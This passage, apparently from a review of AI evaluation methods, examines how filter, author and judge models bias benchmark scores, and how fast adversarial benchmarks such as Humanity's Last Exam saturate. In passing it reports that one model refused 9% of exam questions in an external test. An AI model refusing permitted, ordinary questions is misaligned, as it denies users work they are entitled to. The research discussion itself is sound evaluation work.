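**Repeated attempts.** Lee and colleagues reduced the effect of bad luck by sampling several answers, first without tools and then with them, and dropping questions that the model solved too often. But as the table showed, this leaves a set of questions that more purely reflects the filter model's weaknesses, and more of those questions can be faulty. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that when the makers of MathArena, a platform for testing models on mathematics, built a set of problems that the best models couldn't solve, half of their initial selection was flawed.

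Repeating the final test shows which items a model fails consistently and makes its score more precise, but it doesn't undo the original selection. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), for example, screened mathematics problems against Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 Thinking, then gave each of five tested models five attempts per problem.

Phang and colleagues advise against using the filter model's own score to measure how hard a dataset is. Lee and colleagues left their filter model, gpt-oss, out of their results, and the study of news chatbots excluded the model that had written its adversarial questions. This avoids publishing the most distorted score, but the scores of related models remain distorted. In the example, a model that agrees with the filter on 80% of items scores 31%, which is 19 points below an equally able unrelated model.

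Leaving the filter model out of the ranking deprives readers of a result they may want. FACTS Parametric avoided this by filtering with models that it didn't need to rank. A builder who has to use a leading model as a filter could still publish its score separately, with a clear warning. Phang and colleagues also recommend testing a wide range of models, which makes it easier to see whether low scores are limited to models related to the filter.

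New questions can show whether a failure was specific to one item or part of a broader weakness. In *LivingArena* (2026), models question one another over several games. The study used the first two games to find subjects in which a model had failed, then tested the same subjects with new questions in the next two. The weaknesses recurred, although models answered most of the new questions correctly. They failed 31.4% of the new questions in those subjects and 7.1% in comparison subjects. When a different model had written the questions, the rates were 18.3% and 3.6%.

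New questions on a filter model's weak subjects would therefore remove the bad luck but keep some of the bias. To remove both, the builder needs questions chosen independently of that model. A random sample from the unfiltered pool would work, but its questions would be easier and might not separate the leading models.

The builder could also divide the pool into five parts, filter each with a different model, and score each model only on the four parts that other models filtered. If the models' errors were unrelated, the filter model in the example would score 50% again. Real models share errors, so some bias would remain, and a part filtered by a weak model would be easier than the rest. To compare two of the five models directly, the builder could use the three parts that neither had filtered.

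## Bias in favour of the model that writes or grades the questions

A model that wrote the questions or grades the answers tends to score too high on the finished benchmark, while a model used to filter the questions tends to score too low. Self-bias is the amount by which a model scores better on a benchmark it wrote or grades than on an independent one.

A model that writes a benchmark has three advantages when it takes the test itself. It writes the questions in a style it can interpret easily, and it picks subjects it handles well. It may also repeat mistakes it made in the answer key, and the benchmark then counts them as correct.

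A model can score much higher on a test it wrote if it repeats the mistakes it made in the answer keys. In the earlier example, an author model got 900 of 1,000 answer keys right, and another model with 90% accuracy and unrelated errors scored 81% to 82% against those keys. If the author model takes the test and repeats all its original answers, it scores 100%, although it is no more accurate than the other model.

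*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves that models match their own answer keys, on average, at least as often as they match the key of a model picked at random. Suppose one model answers a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and another answers A 40% and B 60% of the time. On average, they match their own keys 60% of the time and one of the two keys picked at random 52% of the time. The proof covers only the average, so a model with less consistent answers can be an exception. If a model picks A 60% of the time and B otherwise, it matches its own key 52% of the time, but it would match another model's key 58% of the time if that model picked A 90% of the time.

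### Measuring an author's advantage

An author model's raw score on its own test says little, because the test may simply be easy. In two case studies, *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found that model-written versions of reading benchmarks were easier for models than carefully crowdsourced ones. Yuan and colleagues therefore compare each model with a group of reference models:

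relative performance = accuracy of the model ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative performance on the model's own benchmark − relative performance on a human-made benchmark

If a model scores 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%, its relative performance is 1.10. If it then matches their average on the human-made test, its self-bias is 0.10.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a test of mathematics and a test of language understanding. The human-made counterparts were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Where the reference models average 60%, that is a gain of about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

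Some of the seven models had probably been trained on the human-made tests. A statistical check flagged two models in mathematics and four in language understanding. This makes the figures for individual models unreliable, but it can't have produced the averages, because the seven models were also the reference group. Their relative performance on any one benchmark averages exactly 1, whether or not some of them had been trained on it.

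A more serious problem is that dividing by the average doesn't fully remove differences in difficulty. Suppose a strong model writes a hard test, on which it scores 60% and a weak model scores 40%. The weak model writes an easy test, on which it scores 85% and the strong model scores 95%. The strong model's relative performance on its own test is 1.20, and the weak model's is 0.94. The average self-bias is then 0.07, even if neither test favours the model that wrote it.

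This objection has less force against the largest part of the measured bias, because Yuan and colleagues measured that part on human-written questions. They estimated the three advantages separately:

| Source of the advantage | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Human-written questions with the model's own keys | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Subjects | The model's questions, with new wording and new keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
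| Style | Human-written questions in the model's wording, with human keys | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum of the three parts in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. But the parts add up to more than the total self-bias (0.137 compared with 0.103 in mathematics), so they overlap, and the percentages are only a rough guide.

The estimate for subjects is the least certain. It required rewording and answering each model's questions, which would have been too much work for people, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. Two of the seven models also come from OpenAI and may share some of o3-mini's mistakes.

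If wrong answer keys are the main cause of this bias, the most effective protection is a key that doesn't depend on the author model's own knowledge. AutoBencher, for example, got its answers from Wikipedia and by running code.

### Pooling several authors

Yuan and colleagues propose four remedies, all of which need several author models.

1. **Shared topics.** Each author model lists topics and other features for its questions, then draws up a new list from everyone's suggestions.
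2. **Cross-paraphrase.** A randomly chosen model from the group rewrites each question without changing its meaning.
3. **Key correction.** All the models answer each question. The author model reads their answers and reasoning, and then decides on the key again.
4. **Weighted pooling.** The program combines the authors' benchmarks, giving each the same weight at first. It then gives more weight to benchmarks on which the models' scores correlate strongly with their scores on the whole pool, and repeats this until the weights settle.

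The table shows the effect on self-bias and on the correlation between models' scores on the model-written and human-made benchmarks.

| | Mathematics: self-bias | Mathematics: correlation | Language: self-bias | Language: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| Shared topics only | 0.118 | 0.79 | 0.075 | 0.69 |
| Cross-paraphrase only | 0.107 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.68 |
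| Key correction only | 0.111 | 0.83 | 0.058 | 0.71 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| All three, pooled with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| All three, pooled with adjusted weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method raised the average correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and used about 30% more tokens. (The third "human-made" benchmark was HellaSwag, whose wrong endings GPT wrote.)

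Pooling accounted for most of the reduction in bias. If wrong answer keys cause most of the bias, correcting them should have helped more than it did. The correction step probably helped little because it fixed few of the wrong keys. As measured by o3-mini, the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%.

Pooling reduces self-bias because each model wrote only some of the questions. With equal weights, self-bias fell from 0.031 with three question-writing models to 0.008 with seven. But a model that wrote none of the questions gets no such advantage, so a pooled benchmark can be fair to the models that wrote it and still unfair to a newcomer. The adjusted weights add another risk because they favour benchmarks that agree with the pool. If most of the question-writing models make the same mistakes, a benchmark with those mistakes in its answer keys gets more weight.

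### Smaller effects in other studies

*Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) measured self-bias without a human-made test. It took a model's lead over the average model on the dataset it wrote and subtracted its average lead on datasets written by other models. Across six datasets, the results for six models were small and mixed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, Mixtral 8x7B gained an average of 0.061 and GPT-4o gained 0.033, while both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data. Maheshwari and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more biased, but GPT-4o gained more than the smaller GPT-4o mini. Like Yuan and colleagues, they recommend combining data from several models.

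Other teams have looked for self-bias in their own benchmarks and found little. For the coding benchmark *DevBench* (2026), three models from different companies each wrote 684 candidate items. A regression controlling for item difficulty and model ability showed no significant advantage for models from the same company as the model that wrote the item. *UniCode* (2025) compared programming problems by o4-mini with 104 problems by DeepSeek-R1, and six models' scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.984. o4-mini was 0.8 points behind GPT-5 on its own problems and 2.3 points behind on DeepSeek-R1's, but the 1.5-point difference between those gaps is only one or two problems out of 104.

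Coding may be a favourable case, because running a program checks the answer key without relying on the author's opinion. *RoleConflictBench* (2025), which tests how models weigh conflicting social roles, has no such check. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best both on the original scenarios, written by GPT-4.1, and on a second set written by Gemini itself. GPT-4.1 therefore had no advantage large enough to put it first on its own test, but a smaller one could easily go unnoticed.

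### Models that write and grade translation tests

Self-bias can be much larger when the model that writes the questions also grades the answers. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of four languages (Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo). All three models translated every text into English, and the model that wrote the text graded the translations from 1 to 6. Xu and colleagues then used the grades to rank the models on each text, where a lower rank is better. The average ranks are mostly well below 2 because the models often tied.

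| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Each model came first on its own test. To measure self-bias, Xu and colleagues compared a model's rank on its own test with its average rank on the other two. Claude, for example, ranked 1.12 on its own test and averaged 1.67 on the other two, a gain of 0.55 places.

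To isolate the effect of writing the texts, they then kept each model's texts but graded the translations with MetricX, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. To isolate the effect of grading, they had the models grade translations of human-written texts.

| Places gained | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Grading only | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
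| Writing and grading | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

All three models gained more from both writing and grading than from writing alone, and Xu and colleagues conclude from this that the two biases compound. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 gained even more from grading alone. The grading figures come from different texts, so they aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that the two effects add together.

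The measure also counts other models' favouritism. If an impartial model competes with two equally good ones that each rank themselves first, its rank on their tests will be too low, and it will seem to favour itself. The figures therefore show that favouritism exists among the three models, but not exactly how much each one is responsible for.

The models wrote less varied text in these languages than people do. Xu and colleagues examined texts in Aymara and Bemba and found that 22.3% of Gemini's and 5.8% of GPT-4.1's fell into repetition. One of Gemini's Aymara texts about mobile phones repeats the same word dozens of times, and Gemini translated the whole string as "various other activities". Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at cleaning up its own repetitions in this way, which raised its scores on its own test.

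This repetition can't be the whole explanation, because none of Claude's texts had it and Claude gained the most overall. Xu and colleagues point to a more general lack of variety. They measured how closely each text resembled others by the same model, then compared the 50 most similar texts with the 50 most distinctive. With MetricX as the grader, the advantage from writing fell from 0.24 places to 0.17 for Gemini and from 0.30 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1, and it disappeared for Claude. When the models did their own grading, the advantage fell from 0.40 places to 0.25 for Gemini and from 0.69 to 0.60 for Claude, but it didn't change significantly for GPT-4.1.

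When the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, none gained more than 0.15 places. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced translation with open-ended questions like those on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Gemini gained 0.02 places with English questions and 0.39 with Bemba ones, while Claude gained zero and 0.18. GPT-4.1 was an exception, gaining about 0.2 places in English, Korean and Bemba.

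Given these results, the size of self-bias in low-resource translation is a poor guide to its size in other tasks. Xu and colleagues chose low-resource translation partly because the models were too good at translating between major languages. From Chinese to English, average grades were between 5.5 and 6 out of 6, which left hardly any room for favouritism. An English-language exam for leading models is different because the models write varied English but still get many answers wrong. Self-bias in such an exam would probably depend more on the answer keys than on repetitive wording.

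Self-bias also matters less when the models differ greatly in ability. The three models put three weaker open models in the same order, although GPT-4.1 ranked the last, Qwen3-32B, somewhat lower than the other two did.

### Separating favouritism from quality

A judge model that gives its own answers the highest grades may be biased, or its answers may be the best. *Play Favorites* (2025) points out that telling these apart requires an independent measure of quality, such as human grades.

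*CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, includes human grades with which the model judges' grades can be compared. GPT-5.6-Sol was both a writer and a judge. In the one comparison that showed a preference, it graded its own texts and those of two other GPT models too high relative to the human grades. The excess over other companies' models was 0.45 for its own texts and 0.52 for the other GPT models' texts, and the gap between these two figures is well within the margin of error. Excluding a judge's own texts from its grading would therefore not have been enough to remove the bias. The *CSWBench* team also ran a check in which the GPT judge graded no GPT models.

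A benchmark's builder can also regrade everything with an unrelated model. In *Ask-E* (2026), models write questions meant to separate two other models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro helps check the answers. The team repeated the grading with Claude Opus 5, which is unrelated to the models that wrote or answered the questions, and concluded that the results didn't depend on the grader. Using judges from different companies, as Petri 2.0 does, helps only if the judges don't share preferences.

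### When one model is both author and filter

Some benchmark builders have a model write questions and keep only the ones it then fails. Writing the questions raises the model's score and filtering them lowers it, but the two biases do not necessarily cancel.

Suppose an author model writes 1,000 items, of which 100 have wrong answer keys. When tested on them, it solves 90% of the sound items and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 80% of the faulty ones. A rival model also solves 90% of the sound items but matches only 10% of the wrong keys. The builder keeps the items that the author model fails, which are 90 sound ones and 20 faulty ones, and then tests both models on them.

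| | Author model | Rival | Author's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 items | 89% | 82% | 7 points |
| 110 kept items, if the failures were bad luck | 88% | 75% | 13 points |
| 110 kept items, if the failures are lasting | 0% | 75% | −75 points |

If the failures were bad luck, the author model does as well on the kept items as on any others, and its lead grows because faulty items now make up 18% of the test instead of 10%. If the failures are lasting, it fails every item again. The retest formula for filter models describes the cases in between. In this example, the two models would tie if the author model's failures were lasting on about one in seven of the kept items, but a builder has no reason to expect that proportion.

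Filtering also changes the advantage of the model that wrote the questions. When the model always repeats a mistake it made in the answer key, its answer matches the wrong key and the filter removes the item. The faulty items that remain are those it answered differently, possibly correctly. A model that answers very consistently therefore loses the benefit of its wrong keys but may keep its advantages in style and subject.

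**Evidence from real benchmarks.** In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), one model writes short passages that each contain a flaw, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. The same model checks whether each item is valid, tries to solve it, and writes a harder version if it succeeds. Four models each produced 700 items this way. The table, calculated from the published scores, shows each model's lead over the average of the other three on the test it wrote.

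| Author and filter | Lead on the first versions | Lead on the final versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.8 points | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.9 | −1.2 |
| Average | 1.6 | −0.5 |

Each model writes the questions once and answers another model's questions three times, so differences in general ability cancel out of the average. On average, models had a small advantage on their own questions before the filtering and none afterwards, as expected if the two biases roughly offset each other. However, the final average has a standard error of about one point, so a small bias in either direction is still possible. The filter was also weak. The four models solved between 44% and 72% of their own final questions, partly because the program kept a question that the model had solved if it couldn't produce a valid harder one. A filter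 that kept only questions the model had repeatedly failed could have made models score far lower than their competitors on their own questions.

*See What LLMs Cannot Answer* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write a benchmark that targets GPT-4's own weaknesses. The researchers showed the model 189 questions that it had failed and asked it to describe the patterns behind its errors. People helped to refine the descriptions, and GPT-4 used them to write new questions, 1,835 of which made up the benchmark. GPT-4 still scored highest, with 45% correct, compared with 32% for GPT-4o and 24% for Claude 3 Sonnet.

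The filter was mild because the team discarded patterns that rarely caused GPT-4 to fail, rather than individual questions it solved. Self-bias may also have helped GPT-4. Human annotators wrote the answer keys with its assistance, which may have drawn them towards its answers. GPT-4 graded the other models, but people graded GPT-4 and gave it 45%. When GPT-4 graded itself, it gave itself 48%, so generous grading adds only about three points. The rest of its lead could come from the keys, from its style and choice of subjects, or from greater ability on these tasks.

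Different models from the same company can also fill these roles. In *AutoCodeBench* (Chou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 wrote programming problems, the weaker DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite filtered out those it solved in all ten attempts, and DeepSeek-R1 checked the quality of the rest. Claude Opus 4 came first with 52.4%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 with 50.2%. Chou and colleagues suspected a small remaining bias towards DeepSeek. This is plausible because such a lenient filter would do little to offset the advantage of writing the problems.

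A direct test of the net effect would need at least five models. Each model would write a large pool of questions on the same list of subjects. The researchers would then filter each pool separately with each model, keep an unfiltered random sample for comparison, and test all the models with fresh attempts and an independent grader.

The net effect for a given model is its lead on the set it wrote and filtered, minus its lead on a set that two other models wrote and filtered. Researchers should calculate both leads against the same comparison models, none of which helped make either set. Testing the model on one set that it only wrote and another that it only filtered would show the two biases separately. The two biases may not add up to the net effect, because a model that filters its own items removes many of its repeated mistakes.

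Human specialists would also need to check the keys. The researchers should filter with the original keys, as a builder would in practice, and then score every model against both the original and corrected keys. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the authoring model's advantage comes from errors in its keys. The experiment would have to be large, because with 1,000 items in each set and scores near 50%, the standard error of the net effect for one model against one rival could be about three points, larger than the change in the average lead in Yoa and colleagues' results.

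## How long the difficulty lasts, compared with earlier adversarial datasets

Builders accept biased scores and faulty questions because they want a benchmark that stays hard. Earlier adversarial datasets stayed hard for between two months and several years. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen faster than scores on most of those datasets, even though much stronger models filtered its questions.

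### Scores on the older datasets

| Dataset | Released | Best score at release | People | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | 59.2% | 85% (one expert), 88% (five workers voting) | 86.3% (BERT, October 2018), 90.8% (DeBERTa, 2020) |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | 47.3% | 95.6% | 95.3% (GPT-4, March 2023), 95.4% (Claude 3 Opus, March 2024) |
| WinoGrande | July 2019 | 79.1% | 94.0% | 96.1% (ST-MoE-32B, February 2022), 87.5% (GPT-4, March 2023) |
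| ANLI, third round | October 2019 | 48.3% | No comparable score | 74.7% (ST-MoE-32B, February 2022) |

Within two months of SWAG's release, BERT scored higher on it than a human expert, though not higher than the combined score of five crowd workers. HellaSwag was built with the help of stronger models, and nearly four years passed before GPT-4 came within half a point of human accuracy on it.

ANLI is harder to compare with the other datasets because its test sets include only items where other people agreed with the writer's label, so any human score would be high by design.

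The later scores also come from models tested in two different ways. BERT, DeBERTa and Google's ST-MoE-32B were trained on thousands of items from each dataset, while GPT-4 was given only ten HellaSwag examples or five WinoGrande examples in its prompt. This may be why GPT-4 scored lower on WinoGrande than ST-MoE, which was released a year earlier. ST-MoE may also have learned patterns in how people wrote the items, so its 96.1% doesn't prove that it had more common sense than people.

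### Humanity's Last Exam

The scores on Humanity's Last Exam come from tests with different tools and sometimes different questions.

| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Full set, no tools |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | Text-only questions, before corrections |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Web search and code |
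| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 59.0% | No tools, Anthropic's figure |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Artificial Analysis's test, with 9% of questions refused |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | With tools |

The last figure comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Comparing it with o1's 8.0% would overstate how much the models themselves improved, because o1 answered without tools. A fairer endpoint is Claude Fable 5's 59.0%, which Labellerr's *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* quotes from Anthropic's own results, a rise of 51 points in about 17 months.

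Tools seem to add seven or eight points. An online summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview gives the two April scores, which are 7.9 points apart. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* lists 19.5% without tools and 26.5% with search for that much weaker model. If the difference is similar for Fable 5.2, it would score about 66% without tools.

Even two tests of the same model can give different scores. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions when Artificial Analysis tested it. If refusals counted as errors and the model would otherwise have answered 59% of those questions correctly, the refusals would lower its score by about five points, nearly the whole gap between 59% and 53%. However, Artificial Analysis (2026) used a setup that could pass flagged questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, whose answers would have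 recovered some of those points. Differences in prompts or grading probably mattered too.

A model can also score higher because it has seen the answers. The questions have been public since January 2025. In the test of Claude Mythos Preview with tools, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam. Another Claude model checked the transcripts for copied answers, and Anthropic marked confirmed cases wrong. These steps address answers that a model looks up during the test, but not ones it memorised in training. Scores on the organisers' private questions would be a better check.

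Scores on the exam may have little room left to rise. Zhai and colleagues' corrections imply that a model with perfect knowledge would score little more than 75% on the original text-only questions. If Anthropic used those questions, the 74.2% score is close to that limit, and many of the questions still marked wrong may have incorrect answer keys. A model could exceed the limit by memorising the answer keys or making the same mistakes. Scores on HLE-Diamond, the smaller revised set, aren't comparable with these figures.

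Phan and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that models could plausibly exceed 50% by the end of that year. The 40% score in the February 2026 audit suggests that this forecast was slightly early for models without tools. Phan and colleagues also expected a high score to demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions, but not the ability to do independent research.

### BIG-Bench Extra Hard

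When BIG-Bench Extra Hard came out in February 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, with 44.8% on the harmonic mean the builders preferred and 54.2% on a plain average over all questions. Google DeepMind reports 74.4% for Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to run on a workstation. Artificial Analysis had published its own results for that model by 6 April 2026, so the rise took at most about 14 months.

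Google DeepMind doesn't state which average it used, but its 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B is close to the plain average of 18.8% that Kazemi and colleagues reported, and far from their harmonic mean of 4.9%. The right comparison is therefore probably 54.2% to 74.4%. Starting from 44.8%, which is a harmonic mean, would overstate the progress by about nine points.

The benchmark still separates weaker models: scores in the Gemma 4 family range from 21.9% for the smallest model to 74.4% for the largest. Larger models from the leading companies can probably score higher.

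### Comparing the pace

The best score on Humanity's Last Exam for models without tools rose by 51 points in 17 months. The best score on HellaSwag took 46 months to rise by a similar amount, and the best score on ANLI's third round rose by 26 points in 28 months. Only the best score on SWAG rose faster, by 27 points in two months.

Points on different tests aren't equivalent. A model that guesses gets 25% on HellaSwag and 50% on WinoGrande, but almost nothing on questions that require an exact answer. The companies building models in 2025 also had far more money and computing power than those in 2019. The comparison therefore can't show that filtering with stronger models shortens a benchmark's life. SWAG and HellaSwag suggest the opposite, because they came out only nine months apart and differed mainly in the strength of the models used to build them. But a strong filter doesn't guarantee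 that a benchmark will last.

### Why early progress looks faster than it is

Because filtering lowers the scores of the filter model and its relatives, the next model can score higher just by making different mistakes.

In the earlier retest example, the filter model scored 18%, while two equally able models scored 31% and 50%. If the builder announces 18% as the best score and either of the other models comes out a month later, the leaderboard will show a gain of 13 or 32 points without any gain in ability.

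This gain happens only once. A third model that is equally capable, and whose errors are unrelated to those of the first two, will also score about 50%. Differences in errors alone can raise a model's score at most to what it would get on the unfiltered candidates.

For Humanity's Last Exam, that limit could be high. Together, the filter models solved about four in five of the attempted questions, so one of them might have solved more than half by itself. The limit alone therefore doesn't rule out a large rise in scores without real progress.

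Better evidence comes from models of the same period that were not used in the filtering. They already had an advantage because their mistakes differed from those of the models that were used, yet the best of them, o3-mini, scored only 13.4% on the text-only questions, 5.6 points ahead of o1. Even if selection caused that entire lead, it would explain only a small part of the later rise in scores.

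Fable 5's 59% without tools is still about 46 points above 13.4%, and Fable 5.2's 74.2% with tools is about 61 points above it. For differences between models alone to produce such gains, the new models' mistakes would have to overlap with the filter models' mistakes far less than the outside models' did in early 2025. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tend to share more mistakes, which makes this unlikely. Tools and memorised answers may account for some of the rise, but most of it probably reflects better models.

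The highest score at release from a model not used for filtering is therefore a better starting point for measuring progress than the filter model's score. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the stronger reference model scored 20.2% and o3-mini scored 44.8%, so a chart starting with the reference model would show a jump of nearly 25 points before any later model had appeared.

### Rebuilding the benchmark against each new model

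Dynabench was supposed to keep a benchmark hard by collecting new questions written to fool each new model. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies how much this process can improve the models that train on those questions. The theory doesn't cover exams used only for testing, such as Humanity's Last Exam.

In each round, developers train a model on the current data, people find its errors, and the organisers mix those errors into the data for the next round. The final system takes a majority vote among all the models so far. The theory makes several generous assumptions:

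- Each new model's error rate on the current data is within a small amount ε of the best possible.
- People find a representative sample of all the model's errors.
- The data are unlimited, the answer keys are correct, and a perfect model exists.

Suppose ε is 1% and the first dataset represents all the cases that matter. The first model is then wrong on at most 1% of cases. Its errors make up half of the second round's data. The second model is wrong on at most 1% of that data, so it repeats at most 2% of the first model's errors. The two models therefore share errors on at most 0.02% of cases (1% × 2%).

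In the third round, the errors of each of the first two models make up a third of the data, and the third model can repeat at most 3% of each model's errors. It therefore shares errors with the first model on at most 0.03% of all cases. The second model can be wrong on up to 2% of all cases, so the third shares errors with it on at most 0.06%. The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 0.11% of cases. In general, three rounds reduce the error from the order of ε to the order of ε².

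More rounds may not reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for any number of rounds and any weighting of the data and votes, there are cases where the error remains at ε²/8 or more. One reason is that each round's errors become a smaller share of the data as rounds are added. After 99 rounds with equal weights, that share is only 1%, so a model could fail every item from one early round and still meet the 1% target.

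This is a worst case, so the team also ran simulations on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on SNLI. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In place of people, a program gave more weight to each new model's errors. In 100 runs on images and 50 on text, the average error of the majority vote levelled off above zero, and runs that started badly tended to stay bad.

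A more complicated design can do better. The organisers run a three-round process, use its combined errors to start a second one, and then do the same for a third. The majority vote of the three results has an error on the order of ε³, but the design requires nine rounds of data collection. Shirali and colleagues note that no published study had gone beyond 20 rounds, so another level, which would require 27, may be impractical.

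The process works much less well if some answer keys are wrong. Suppose 5% of cases have random yes-or-no labels. A model will be marked wrong on about half of these, or 2.5% of all cases. If its other errors make up at most 1% of all cases, at least 71% of the errors that people collect will come from the randomly labelled cases. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that when the share of cases with random labels exceeds ε, those cases come to make up a substantial share of the data. Models trained on those data can then do badly on ordinary cases.

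### What this implies for automated loops

AutoBencher and AdversaBench search for weaknesses in models that don't change between rounds, so the theory doesn't apply to them directly. It becomes relevant if a developer trains each new model on the questions the previous one failed.

An author model makes it easy to run more rounds, but the theory doesn't guarantee that rounds after the third will help. The theory's assumptions are also less realistic when a model writes the questions, because the errors the model finds may not be representative and some of its answer keys will be wrong. Checking the keys in each round is therefore likely to be more useful than adding rounds.

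If a benchmark is used only for testing, builders can avoid the dilution problem by testing models on every round, as the Dynabench founders suggested, and reporting each round's score separately. A model that has lost an old skill will then score lower on the early rounds. The builder still has to pay for new questions and for checking them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites these costs as a reason why it is hard to update benchmarks as fast as models improve.

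*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* tests a way to keep using questions that models already solve. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly, which a filter would discard. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions, and the researchers used these comparisons to predict how newer models would do on harder questions. The squared error was 5.3 times smaller than if they had assumed every new model was as good as the average older one.

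In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat the simple assumption in four of ten half-year periods, even though that assumption should be easy to beat when models are improving quickly. It also underestimated the first models trained to reason at length, which appeared in early 2025. The method could extend a benchmark's useful life, but it may fail when a new kind of model appears.

### The two generations compared

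The table separates the newer benchmarks by whether strong models filtered or wrote the questions.

| | Datasets from 2018 to 2021 | Strong models as filters | Strong models as authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Small models, usually fine-tuned for one task | One or more general-purpose models, often among the best available | A strong author model, guided by other models' failures |
| Writer | Crowdworkers, or a small language model for wrong endings | Specialists, paid writers, researchers or programs | The author model |
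| Source of the answer key | Everyday knowledge or a short text | The writer's expertise, published facts or a program | A document, working code or a problem with a known answer |
| Checking the key | Easy for most careful readers | Easy for short facts, slow and unreliable for research-level questions | Easy if a program or document settles the answer, otherwise difficult |
| Cost per item | About $0.20 to $1 | About $200 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, much less for generated questions | About $0.03 to $0.30 for AutoBencher and CHASE, before human checks |
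| Time to saturation | Two months for SWAG, nearly four years for HellaSwag | Humanity's Last Exam went from 8% to 59% without tools in 17 months and may be near its limit | Unclear, but a builder can generate a new set cheaply |
| Model at a disadvantage | The filter model and its relatives | The filter models and their relatives | Models unrelated to the author, unless the author also filters |
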